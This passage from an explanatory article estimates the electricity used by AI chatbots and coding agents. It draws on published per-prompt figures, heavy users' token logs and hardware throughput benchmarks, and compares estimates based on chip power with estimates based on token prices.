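Critics sometimes object that most per-prompt figures leave out training. Rough estimates suggest that including it raises the figure for a ChatGPT prompt from 0.3 Wh to about 0.5 Wh. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 MW for about three months, while answering a billion ChatGPT messages a day at 0.3 Wh took about 12.5 MW. Spread over the nine months that GPT-4o had then been in use, the training run adds about 60% to the energy per prompt. Masley also arrives at about 0.5 Wh, by assuming that about 40% of the electricity used for AI in the United States goes to training.

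The final training run accounted for less than a quarter of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing, according to Ostrovsky. If energy use were proportional to spending, including all of that computing would raise the energy per prompt to 1 Wh or somewhat more, and 20 prompts a day would average roughly a watt.

Whether to count the energy used for training depends on the question. Sending one more prompt doesn't cause any more training, so someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe can ignore it. But companies train models because they expect people to use them, so a fair estimate of the energy a billion users consume together has to include it.

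Other omissions are much smaller. Masley cites a study in which manufacturing accounted for about 4% of an AI chip's emissions, and he estimates that sending an answer over the internet uses well under a thousandth of a watt-hour. He also considers the claim that each user makes AI seem normal and draws in others. He calculates that even if every prompt led friends to send ten more, it would take 200 prompts a day to raise an American's emissions by 1%.

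### What companies choose to publish

Companies decide which figures to release and what to count in them. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, points out that the numbers published by OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral can't be properly compared because they count different things, cover different workloads and use different units. Google reported that a prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that this figure omits the water that power stations use. Masley, who defends chatbots, includes that water and estimates about 2 millilitres per prompt.

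For energy, though, some evidence doesn't depend on the companies' word. Epoch AI published its estimate of 0.3 Wh before Altman or Google published theirs, so it can't have fitted its figure to match. Outsiders can also measure open models directly. The ML.ENERGY benchmark recorded 0.21 Wh per answer for Llama 3.1 405B, counting only the chips. Google measured total energy at 1.7 times that of the chips, and the same ratio would bring Llama to about 0.36 Wh. It now looks unlikely that the estimates for short text answers are wrong by a factor of ten.

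The evidence is thinner for uses other than short answers. Figures for short answers are a poor guide to the energy used by a product that searches the web, reasons at length and checks its own work, and Mytton argues that researchers should measure energy per completed task instead. Garland and Heneghan want providers to disclose the mean energy of each type of request and how many model calls each one triggers. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) saw little sense in discouraging personal use of chatbots but suggested that governments may have to make companies report their electricity and water use.

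### Small for one person, large in total

Ivana Drobnjak, a computer scientist at University College London, says in *Knowable Magazine*'s *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots* that "Individual choices are not meaningless". The magazine advises keeping prompts short and limiting the length of answers. The advice is sound, since most of the energy goes into writing the answer. But halving the length of 20 ordinary answers a day would save only about 3 Wh, the energy used in driving ten feet. Avoiding one unnecessary deep-reasoning request would save more. Garland and Heneghan estimate that such a request uses about 5.5 Wh on average, 20 times as much as an ordinary chat.

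Small amounts do add up across a billion users. Masley replies that everything else those people do adds up too, so if chatbots are a tiny share of each person's energy use, they are also a tiny share of their combined energy use. That is correct for chatbots. Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* accepts this, calling AI "a rounding error" in a personal carbon footprint, but finds more reason to worry about the total and about the infrastructure companies are building in the expectation of much heavier use.

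Chatbots account for very little of that total. Ritchie works through an IEA calculation in which people send 10 billion chatbot queries a day, about four times as many as ChatGPT alone reports. At a generous 1 Wh each, those queries would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the 155 TWh used by data centres built for AI in 2025. Companies don't publish what the other 98% was used for. Ritchie suggests training, images and video, business software, and AI that people never asked for, such as summaries in search results and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

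The 155 TWh averages about 2 W for every person on Earth, or about 18 W for each of the billion people who use ChatGPT every week. The 2 W is nearly nine times what the 20 prompts account for, and giving up the chatbot would remove hardly any of it. The electricity use is also very unevenly spread. Data centres of all kinds use about 5% of American electricity and more than 20% of Ireland's, so a load that is trivial per person can still strain grids.

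## What people who run AI agents all day use

Agents use some of the electricity that chatbots don't account for, and the usual figures per prompt are a poor guide to how much. In The Climate Brink, Hausfather calls the chatbot estimates "basically right" but says they no longer describe how engineers and scientists work with AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. He estimates that they used 170 kWh, about 600 times the roughly 0.3 kWh they would have used at the 0.24 Wh Google reports for a chatbot prompt.

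He is one of three heavy users who have published estimates from their own records. The others are Simon Couch, a software developer, and Hadley Wickham, a statistician known for his data analysis tools. Their estimates range from 1.3 kWh on a working day to 6 kWh every day of the year. All three know almost exactly how many tokens they used, because the software keeps logs. They can't know the energy per token, because no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another (Heatmap, *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?*, 2026).

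### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each time an agent takes a step, such as opening a file or running a command, its software sends the model the whole record so far: the instructions, the user's request, and every earlier action with its result. The model then chooses the next action, and the outcome makes the record longer. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) calls this a "context snowball", where the context is the text the model receives.

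In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) gives the example of asking Claude Code to familiarise itself with a folder of files. Before he typed a word, the context already held almost 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. His one message then set off 5 to 10 model calls, each longer than the last.

The total number of tokens an agent reads grows much faster than the number of calls it makes. If the context starts at *c* tokens and each call adds *g* more, *n* calls read *nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. An agent that starts at 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each call reads 3.45 million tokens in 50 calls, although its context grows to only about 120,000 tokens. In 100 calls it reads 11.9 million.

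Reprocessing all that text at every call would waste a lot of computation, so servers store the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token and that later tokens will need. Loading these numbers at the next call is called a cache read. In the 50-call example, about 97% of the tokens would be cache reads.

A cache read takes far less energy than processing new text, but the server still has to store and move the cached numbers. The model uses all of them to write each new token, so writing takes more energy as the context grows. Long contexts also fill the chip's memory, leaving room for fewer users at once. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that agentic queries use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones, partly for this reason.

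### Couch's sessions

Couch usually runs two or three copies of Claude Code for a few hours of his working day. To estimate their energy use from his logs, he started from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, which estimates that a question with 100,000 tokens of input uses about 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for tokens the model writes as for tokens it reads, and he assumed that energy follows the same ratio. That gives 390 Wh per million tokens read and 1,950 Wh per million written. Cache reads cost a tenth as much as fresh input, so he assumed they use a tenth of the energy, 39 Wh per million.

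His median session had 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, and came to 41 Wh, about 140 times a typical chatbot query. His median day came to 1,300 Wh, which he compares to running the dishwasher an extra time or keeping a second refrigerator.

Couch calls this "napkin math", and Epoch AI's figure for long inputs was a pessimistic estimate for a 2024 model. He did check the result by scaling it up to Anthropic's revenue. He was spending $15 to $20 a day on tokens, which works out to about 75 Wh per dollar. If all of Anthropic's revenue, then about $10 billion a year, came from tokens at that rate, the company would need about 85 MW to serve its customers. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, had estimated that Anthropic used more than 80 MW.

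### Hausfather's eight weeks

Hausfather's logs cover 31 May to 25 July 2026. His prompts led to just over 14,000 model calls, about 12 for each prompt, and those calls processed 3.2 billion tokens. The average call processed about 230,000 tokens, nine times as many as in Couch's median session. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads, and about 0.4% were text that Claude wrote.

Claude Code writes several lines to its log for each reply and repeats the full token count on every one, so adding up the lines gives about 2.2 times the true total. Hausfather counted each reply once. He also noticed that Claude, which helped with the analysis, was double-counting files he had stored twice.

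Hausfather used three published methods to estimate the energy per token. One comes from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the carbon accounting company Watershed. For a large, efficient cloud operator, it proposes 0.32 Wh per 1,000 tokens read and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 written, plus 10% for the building. Hausfather assumed, based on Anthropic's prices, that a cache read takes 10% of the energy of fresh input, and he tried 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits. The table shows the calculation with his rounded token counts.

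| kWh over eight weeks | Cache reads at 1% | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.07 billion cache reads | 10 | 98 | 246 |
| 115 million tokens of new input | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 13 million tokens written | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Building, 10% | 6 | 15 | 29 |
| Total | 65 | 162 | 324 |

These totals are close to his published estimate of 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330. Almost all of the range comes from the assumption about cache reads, which account for two-thirds of the energy in the middle column. Without caching, the same work would have taken about 1,100 kWh.

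His second method uses Couch's factors, which give about 200 kWh for the same tokens. The third, a tool called claude-carbon, estimates energy from Anthropic's prices. Couch's factors also rely on those prices, as does the 10% figure for cache reads, so the three methods are less independent than Hausfather says and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Bistline and colleagues derived the Watershed factors from Google's 0.24 Wh for a median chatbot prompt, which they assumed to be about 500 tokens long. Hausfather's calls were hundreds of times longer, and Bistline and colleagues warn that fixed factors like these tend to undercount work with long contexts. They also offer a higher set for use when nothing is known about the operator, which would put Hausfather at about 500 kWh. The lower set is the more reasonable choice because Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon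 and Google.

Over the eight weeks, he used 170 kWh, an average of 3.0 kWh a day (1.2 to 5.9). That is equivalent to a steady 125 W, about a tenth of what an average American home uses. His use varied a lot from day to day. On the heaviest day, when several agents worked through a large geographical analysis at the same time, he used about 11 kWh, more than an electric car needs for a typical day's driving.

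### Wickham's six months

Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, starts from the power draw of a server with eight GB300 chips running the open model Kimi K3. The chips draw up to 11.2 kW and the rest of the server about 1.5 kW. With a PUE of 1.25, the total is 15.9 kW.

Wickham used a speed of about 6,000 tokens a second per chip, or 48,000 for the server, which comes to 124 billion tokens a month. He assumed the server runs at 75% load and so handles 93 billion. An idle chip still draws about 30% of its full power, so a server at 75% load uses about 10% more energy per token than at full load. Wickham therefore raised the server's draw by 10%, to 17.5 kW, and divided a month's energy by 93 billion tokens to get 0.14 kWh per million tokens.

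This counts the lower load twice, because a server at 75% load can't draw more power than at full load. Wickham puts idle power at 30% of full power, so at 75% load the server should draw that 30% plus three-quarters of the remaining 70%. That is 82.5% of 15.9 kW, or about 13 kW. Over a month it would use 9,400 kWh for 93 billion tokens, or about 0.10 kWh per million tokens.

The speed he used is plausible for a service that doesn't need to respond quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* prices an hour of the same type of chip at $2.26 and a million tokens at $0.11 when each user receives 53 tokens a second, which works out to about 5,700 tokens a second per chip. The benchmark replays real coding-agent sessions, in which the context grows at every turn and most of it comes from the cache, so its speeds suit this kind of use. But when each user receives 142 tokens a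 second, a million tokens cost $0.30 and the chip handles only about 2,100 tokens a second. If it draws the same power, each token then takes nearly three times as much energy.

From May to November 2026, Wickham's coding agents used about 6 billion tokens, which cost $5,871. He estimates that they used about 1,200 kWh, a rate of 2,200 kWh a year, or an average of 250 W. With the load corrected, the annual rate falls to about 1,650 kWh, or 190 W. Like Hausfather, he leaves out the energy used to train the models and make the chips.

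### Does energy follow price?

Kimi K3 handled only about a sixth of Wickham's tokens. Most of the rest went to closed models from Anthropic, whose size and hardware are secret, so he assumed that a model's energy use per token is proportional to its price. Kimi K3 cost him $0.69 per million tokens, and he estimated that it used 0.14 kWh to process them. That works out to 0.20 kWh per dollar, which he applied to his spending on every model.

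His reason is that electricity is the main extra cost of serving one more token. That may be true once a company owns its chips, but electricity is a very small part of the price. At 10 cents a kWh, a million tokens on Kimi K3 would use about one cent of electricity, compared with 11 cents of chip time and the 69 cents that Wickham paid. A better reason to expect price and energy to move together is that a larger model occupies chips for longer, and chip time costs money and uses electricity.

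Some evidence comes from CLEER, a set of energy estimates that the Sustainable AI Group launched in September 2026. Luccioni, who led the measurements of BLOOM, and Boris Gamazaychikov founded the group. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, measuring energy use at different speeds and on different hardware, then matched each closed model to open ones that perform similarly. In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper one had the higher estimated energy use.

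Ranking two models by price therefore gives the right order of energy use about four times in five. Within a company's range, energy use also looks roughly proportional to price, though a correct ranking alone doesn't guarantee that. The group found that the most capable versions, such as Anthropic's Opus, used nearly four times as much energy on average as light ones such as Haiku. When Couch wrote, Opus cost five times as much as Haiku.

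Dropping the assumption gives a rough lower limit. If every token had used as much energy as one on Kimi K3, Wickham's corrected total would be about 1,150 kWh a year, or 130 W. Most of the difference comes from Claude Fable 5, which accounted for 43% of his spending but 24% of his tokens. Saporiti (2026) reports in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* that CLEER puts Anthropic's models above their competitors and shows a marked gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5. So the assumption probably moves his estimate in the right direction, but by an uncertain amount.

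Couch's check against Anthropic's revenue doesn't rule out Wickham's estimate of 200 Wh per dollar. On the same $10 billion, that estimate would imply about 230 MW for customers, which is also well within Anthropic's total capacity of more than 1 GW.

### How far the estimates agree

Wickham used fewer tokens than Hausfather, about 31 million a day compared with 57 million, but his estimate is twice as high because it uses a higher figure for energy per token.

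| Estimate | Average tokens per call | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hausfather | 230,000 | 53 (22 to 103) |
| Couch, median session | 25,000 | 69 |
| Wickham, load corrected | not reported | 100 |
| Wickham, as published | not reported | 140 |
| *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, two projects | 360,000 and 416,000 | 237 and 263 |

The last row comes from *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of two software projects carried out with agents. For one project, with 1,147 calls and 477 million tokens, the standard calculator EcoLogits gave 4 kWh. A method that includes the computation needed to use a long context gave 126 kWh, 31 times as much. For the other project, the ratio was 38. If the higher rate applied to Hausfather's tokens, he would be using about 14 kWh a day, an average of 600 W. But the method relies on outsiders' guesses at the size of closed models, and these guesses differ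 by a factor of up to 3.5. It also applies measurements from one older chip to all the models.

Estimates for a single task differ even more, mostly because people mean different things by a task. Bistline and colleagues say that one request to an agent can trigger from 5 to more than 50 model calls, and Hausfather reads a range of 50 to 500 Wh from their chart of agent tasks. They estimated that range by scaling up the figure for a chatbot, rather than measuring it. Hausfather's median session used more, about 600 Wh, with more than a hundred calls and around 10 million tokens. It used about 17 times as many tokens as Couch's 41 Wh session and about 15 times as much energy, so the two estimates of energy per token are close.

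Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* compares chat and agentic sessions on the same model. A typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one used more than 100 times as much. The dashboard bases the sessions on public records of real conversations and coding work, and counts the energy used by servers, idle machines and cooling as well as chips. Its default PUE is 1.45, compared with about 1.1 for the largest operators. The higher PUE raises the totals but not the ratio between the two kinds of session.

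The ratio of 27 is far below Hausfather's 600 because he compared an agent's energy use with that of one chatbot prompt, and a chat session may contain several prompts. Boettiger, who tracks the power drawn by chips that run agents, cites a 2025 study in which agents that make repeated attempts at a problem used 62 to 137 times more energy per task than a simpler method. These comparisons all support an estimate that agents use tens to hundreds of times more energy than chatbots, but none gives a multiplier that would hold for every user.

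### In miles and as a share of the world's electricity

| | kWh a day | Continuous power | Same energy in a petrol car | Same energy in an electric car | World electricity if everyone did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, working day | 1.3 | 54 W | 0.9 miles | 4 miles | 12% |
| Hausfather | 3.0 | 125 W | 2 miles | 10 miles | 28% |
| Wickham, load corrected | 4.5 | 190 W | 3 miles | 15 miles | 43% |
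| Wickham, as published | 6.0 | 250 W | 4 miles | 20 miles | 56% |
| Hausfather's heaviest day | 11 | 460 W | 7 miles | 37 miles | 103% |

Hausfather's 3.0 kWh a day would take a typical American petrol car about 2 miles or an electric car 10. Counting the fuel burnt at power stations, with the world's present electricity mix, raises the petrol car's distance to about 4.5 miles, still far less than the 31 miles that the typical American car covers in a day. Averaged over 24 hours, his use is about a twentieth of the 2.5 kW that one GB300 needs at full load, including its share of the server and the building.

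If all 8.2 billion people used a steady 125 W this way, the total would be about 1 TW, or 28% of the world's present electricity. At Wickham's published figure, it would be 2 TW, or 56%. Hausfather's range for cache reads gives 11% to 56%, so the uncertainty about that one assumption is as large as the difference between the two men's estimates.

These people are far from typical users. Hausfather works at Stripe, a payments company in Silicon Valley, and says he uses the latest AI tools more than most people. Wickham spent more than $900 a month on tokens. People who suspect they use a lot are also the most likely to check their logs and publish the results. Ritchie's hypothetical heavy user gives an agent 24 tasks a day, which uses 2.4 kWh, and even that is far more than most people ask of an agent.

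The price of a subscription gives a rough idea of how much energy a more ordinary user consumes. The plan that now includes OpenAI's Dots costs $20 a month. At Couch's and Wickham's rates, $20 worth of tokens would take 1.5 to 4 kWh, an average of 2 to 5.5 W over the month. Subscribers may get more tokens for their money than people who pay by the token, so someone who uses the plan to its limit could consume several times as much.

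Today's demand from agents therefore looks modest. If all of the 10 to 20 million people Brockman counted as users of agents in June 2026 used as much power on them as Hausfather does, they would need 1.3 to 2.5 GW, at most about as much as two data centres the size of the one in Abilene. A billion people each using as much as he does would need 125 GW, or 3.4% of the world's electricity.

How much energy a wider group would use depends on how many tokens a day's work takes. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests watching whether this number stays between the low millions and the low tens of millions, the current range for some analysis and programming agents. At Hausfather's rate, 10 million tokens take about half a kilowatt-hour. His own use, 57 million tokens a day, is already above that range. Stanford Digital Economy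 Lab reports that agents can't predict how many tokens a task will need.

If everyone on Earth used agents as heavily as Hausfather, chips would run short before electricity did. His agents generated about 2.6 tokens a second, averaged over day and night, so everyone together would need about 22 billion a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips in existence at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on context length. His contexts are very long, which points to the lower end unless caching avoids most of the extra work. At 500 million tokens a second, those chips could have served about 190 million people with his level of use.

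## How many people can share one accelerator

Chatbot users can share a chip because each one needs very little of its time. By Epoch AI's figure, an answer takes one second of an H100's time. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would therefore use 20 of the day's 86,400 seconds, so one H100 could serve about 4,300 such people. If the questions arrived evenly around the clock, about 2 million H100s could answer 20 a day from everyone on Earth, compared with the 10 billion chips Brockman wanted.

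An agent occupies much more of a chip. How much more depends largely on how many other people's requests the chip can process at once.

### Why chips serve many people at once

To write a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At four bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds to move them all once. This time is the same whether the rack is writing for 200 people or 800, because each pass writes a token for everyone in the batch. Each extra person adds only their own stored conversation, which for 8,000 tokens of text is less than 0.1% of the model's size.

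When a model reads a prompt, it processes the tokens together, so one pass through the parameters covers thousands of tokens and nearly all the time goes on arithmetic. A second person's prompt needs as much arithmetic as the first. Computing speed therefore limits how fast a chip reads, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data, limits how fast it writes. The arithmetic circuits are mostly idle during writing, so operators use them to start reading the next prompts.

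In Epoch AI's example, each person sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. A batch takes 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per person. Moving the data takes 869 milliseconds, plus half a millisecond per person. With 100 people, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919, so the rack spends about 9 milliseconds on each person. With 870 people, both take about 1,305 milliseconds, and the rack spends 1.5 milliseconds on each person. Adding more people after that makes everyone wait longer without reducing the time per person.

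That is about 12 people per chip at any one moment. Prompts of 25,000 tokens need so much more computation that the balance comes at about 130 people, fewer than two per chip. Epoch AI also fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and estimated that real racks reached only about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth.

Energy measurements confirm the difference between reading and writing. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with batches of different sizes. As the batches grew, the energy per token written fell steeply, while the energy per token read stayed constant apart from the extra energy used by padding prompts to equal length. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on two generations of Nvidia chip and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three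 to five.

The saving comes from static power, which a chip draws whether or not it is working. A chip with only 60% of its circuits busy still draws static power for all of them, so low utilisation raises the energy per token.

Memory limits the size of the batch, because the chip has to store every conversation it is working on. Chung and colleagues ran the model Qwen 3 32B on one B200, a chip of the GB200's generation, and found that it could handle 512 ordinary chats at once but only 128 long reasoning problems. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and took 2.1 times as much energy per token, so each answer used 23 times as much energy.

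A count of tokens is only a rough guide to energy use. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured 86 models on heavily loaded chips. In 18% to 24% of the pairs they compared, the model that wrote more tokens used less energy. One model used 23 times as much energy as another that wrote almost the same number of tokens.

### What speed costs

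In a small batch, each person's tokens arrive sooner, but fewer people share the work of moving the parameters. In one SemiAnalysis test (*InferenceX Articles*, 2026), raising each user's speed from about 25 tokens a second to 260 cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. One user at the higher speed therefore took up more than a whole chip.

Some customers already have something close to Brockman's dedicated GPU, but only for the few seconds an answer takes. TileRT, a program for very fast responses, serves one request at a time using all eight B200s in a server, and in SemiAnalysis's tests it generated at least 340 tokens a second. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai use it for the fast versions of their models.

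Speed also matters for agents. SemiAnalysis measures it by replaying 393 of its staff's Claude Code sessions on different chips. In the DeepSeek tests in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the median call had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. *GLM 5.3 744B — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) gives the results for an open model with 744 billion parameters. The last column of the table converts them to energy.

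| Speed for each user (tokens a second) | Total per GB300 chip (tokens a second) | Total per megawatt (tokens a second) | kWh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 16,586 | 7.8 million | 0.036 |
| 187 | 8,232 | 3.9 million | 0.07 |
| 240 | 4,925 | 2.3 million | 0.12 |

The totals appear to include text read from the cache, as Hausfather's do. The energy per token more than triples when the speed increases by less than a factor of two.

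Chung and colleagues point out that tokens per second per megawatt is the inverse of energy per token. An operator who can't get more power can serve more people only by using less energy per token. Newer chips help. In Nvidia's own tests at 160 tokens a second per user, a Rubin rack produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack.

### Sharing out 10 gigawatts

The simplest estimate of how many people a power supply could serve uses only the chip's rated power and top speed. A GB300 draws 1,400 W and can do 14 million billion four-bit calculations a second, so each calculation takes a ten-trillionth of a joule (a joule is one watt for one second). A model with a trillion active parameters needs two calculations per parameter for each token, which takes 0.2 joules. At that rate, 10 GW, the size of the deal between OpenAI and Nvidia, would give 300 million Americans 167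 tokens a second each, continuously. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 8 tokens a second.

A more realistic estimate gives each American about a third as much. It assumes that each chip uses 2,500 W, including its share of the rack and the building, and reads at 60% of its top speed. One chip then reads about 4,500 tokens a second, and 10 GW gives each American 52 tokens a second.

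Writing tokens uses only 5% to 15% of a chip's computing speed, and AI companies typically charge five times as much for a token written as for a token read. If writing a token also takes five times as much energy, the 10 GW would give each American 10 written tokens a second. The same power shared among everyone in the world would give each person 2.2 tokens read or 0.5 written a second.

Half a token a second is about 30,000 words a day, far more than most people would read from a chatbot but not enough for a heavy user of agents. Each second, Hausfather's agents wrote an average of 2.6 tokens, read about 24 new ones and loaded more than 600 from the cache. If a cache read takes a tenth of the energy of fresh reading, his power use is about 56 W under the more realistic estimate, a little under half of his own central figure.

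Both versions assume a trillion active parameters, which is high. Kimi K2.6 activates about 32 billion for each token, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion in all, activates 49 billion. Epoch AI guesses 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5. With fewer active parameters, a chip could read many more tokens. The gain in writing would be smaller, because the chip still has to move nearly all the parameters for a large batch.

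### Hausfather's share of a chip

At Wickham's speed of 6,000 tokens a second, a GB300 processes about 518 million tokens a day. Hausfather's agents processed about 57 million a day, so about nine people with his usage could share one chip. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured with GLM 5.3, between 7 and 25 such people could share a chip, depending on how fast they wanted their answers.

His average call processed 230,000 tokens, well above the benchmark's median. Quilici and colleagues report that one server with eight B300 chips, which are closely related to the GB300, ran 384 agent sessions at once, or 48 per chip. The server's fast memory could hold about 43 million tokens of conversation, which is about 112,000 per session. At 230,000 tokens each, about half as many sessions would fit in that memory.

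He also used Claude, which may be larger than GLM 5.3. Quilici and colleagues put Claude Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM 5.3. That is a reason to use Wickham's speed, which is for Kimi K3, rather than the faster GLM results.

Use also varies over time. On his heaviest day, Hausfather used nearly four times as much energy as on an average day, which would take up about two-fifths of a chip. If nine people like him all worked the same eight hours, they would need three chips during those hours, and the operator would have to find other customers for the chips at night. Big companies can do this more easily because they have users in every time zone.

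A test of agents that run nonstop comes closer to what Brockman had in mind. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays coding agents' work and counts how many agents a system can run at once at a given speed. Nvidia reports that a GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 57.5 agents, most of them getting at least 30 tokens a second. An H200, an upgraded H100 with the same power rating, supported 1.4 agents.

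The real gap between the two chips is probably smaller than the measured one. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and said that it might be able to perform better. The agents' calls also averaged about 27,000 tokens, around an eighth the length of Hausfather's.

Nvidia's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt works out to 16 W each, but Artificial Analysis counts only the power the chips draw. A GB300 uses 2.5 kW all-in, which raises the figure to about 43 W per agent. Giving each of 8.2 billion people one such agent would take about 140 million chips and 360 GW, a tenth of the world's present electricity supply. That number of chips is much closer to Altman's 100 million than to Brockman's 10 billion.

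| Use | Chip | People per chip | Power per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short chatbot questions a day | H100 | 4,300 | 0.25 W |
| One coding agent, always on | GB300 | 57 | 43 W |
| Hausfather's tokens, GLM 5.3, slowest speed | GB300 | 25 | 100 W |
| Hausfather's tokens, Wickham's speed | GB300 | 9 | 275 W |
| Hausfather's tokens, GLM 5.3, fastest speed | GB300 | 7.5 | 335 W |
| One coding agent, always on | H200 | 1.4 | 1,100 W |
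| Dedicated chip | GB300 | 1 | 2,500 W |

The table uses the GB300's full power of 2.5 kW, 1.5 kW for the H200 and an average of 1.05 kW for the H100. One person would need to keep 57 coding agents busy day and night to use a GB300 fully. Brockman's talk of fleets of agents suggests he expects people to do that.

### Working back from token prices

Estimating energy from the price of tokens gives much higher results. Suppose that AI does the work of a billion people for 250 days a year, and that a day's work for one person takes 12 million tokens. Records of agents doing analysts' work, such as building charts and financial models, suggest 7 to 30 million. If a million tokens sell for $1.40, running the service takes 60% of the price, and electricity is 12% of the running cost, then a million tokens use about 10 cents' worth of electricity. At 6 cents per kWh, that is 1.7 kWh. The year's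 work would use about 5,000 TWh, nearly a sixth of the world's electricity.

Estimates based on hardware or measured prompts are much lower. The estimates from Hausfather, Wickham and the GLM 5.3 tests are all between about 0.04 and 0.14 kWh per million tokens. At 0.05 to 0.15 kWh, the same billion workers would need 150 to 450 TWh a year, at most 1.4% of the world's electricity.

Most of the gap comes from electricity's assumed share of the price, which the price-based estimate puts at about 7% (12% of 60%). SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn more than $100 billion a year from every gigawatt of GB300s by selling tokens through their programming interfaces. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, which costs about $530 million at 6 cents a kWh. At that revenue, electricity is about half a percent of the price, so $1.40 worth of tokens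 uses about 0.12 kWh, in line with the hardware estimates.

The 60% figure comes from company accounts. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI spent $2.5 billion delivering its services and had revenue of $4.3 billion. But that spending includes serving hundreds of millions of free users, so it overstates the cost of the tokens that customers buy. The 12% figure may also be too high for new data centres, which cost roughly $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt to use. Electricity at 6 cents a kWh is about 5% of that.

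Couch's check against Anthropic's revenue also suggests that the price-based estimate is too high. The estimate's assumptions imply 1.2 kWh for every dollar customers spend, six times Wickham's figure. On revenue of $10 billion a year, Anthropic would have needed about 1.4 GW just to serve customers, but its total capacity, which it also used for training, was somewhere above 1 GW.

The hardware estimates are the better guide to today's agents, whose tokens are mostly cache reads. They would be too low for work that involves writing far more tokens. At the 2.5 kW and 4,500 tokens a second in the estimate for 10 GW, writing a million tokens takes about 0.8 kWh, though that is for a very large model. The number of tokens in a day's work is just as uncertain, and jobs harder than building charts could take 100 million.

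### How much work a chip can do

To estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with the chips it had in 2025, Epoch AI put the company's computing power for serving users at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s and assumed that they ran at 5% to 30% of top speed. It combined this with an estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic to get about 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then compared this with a day of human work in two ways. Someone thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would think the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But when the research organisation METR gave GPT-5 software tasks that take people an hour, the model typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on each. At that rate, eight hours of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal that of 2.4 to 24 million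 workers. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

At 1.5 kW each, the 480,000 H100s would use about 17 GWh a day. Divided among 7 million workers, that is 2.5 kWh for a day's work, less energy than a typical American petrol car uses in two miles. Across the confidence interval, this figure ranges from about 0.06 kWh to 43 kWh, and the upper end is nearly as much as the same car uses in a day.

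caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, a blog post, takes a different route, from the price of AI work on METR's tasks to the cost of renting chips. The result is that half an hour on an H100 does an hour of expert work, on tasks that AI can already do reliably. That makes 6 kWh for an eight-hour day, about 2.4 times Epoch AI's central figure. On this basis, all the Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, could have supplied 8 million hours of work every hour, against a global workforce of about a billion knowledge workers.

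At 2.5 to 6 kWh a day, a billion digital workers would use about 600 to 1,500 TWh a year, or 2% to 5% of the world's electricity. This is more than the hardware estimates, partly because both calculations assume H100s, which produce far fewer tokens per watt than a GB300. It is still well below the 5,000 TWh estimated from token prices.

The comparison with human workers applies only to tasks that AI can do, and even there it favors AI. METR usually rates a model by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Failed attempts also use electricity, so if people accept only half of an agent's work, each accepted job takes on average twice the energy of a single attempt, and someone also has to spend time checking the work.

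## Whether efficiency gains outpace growing use

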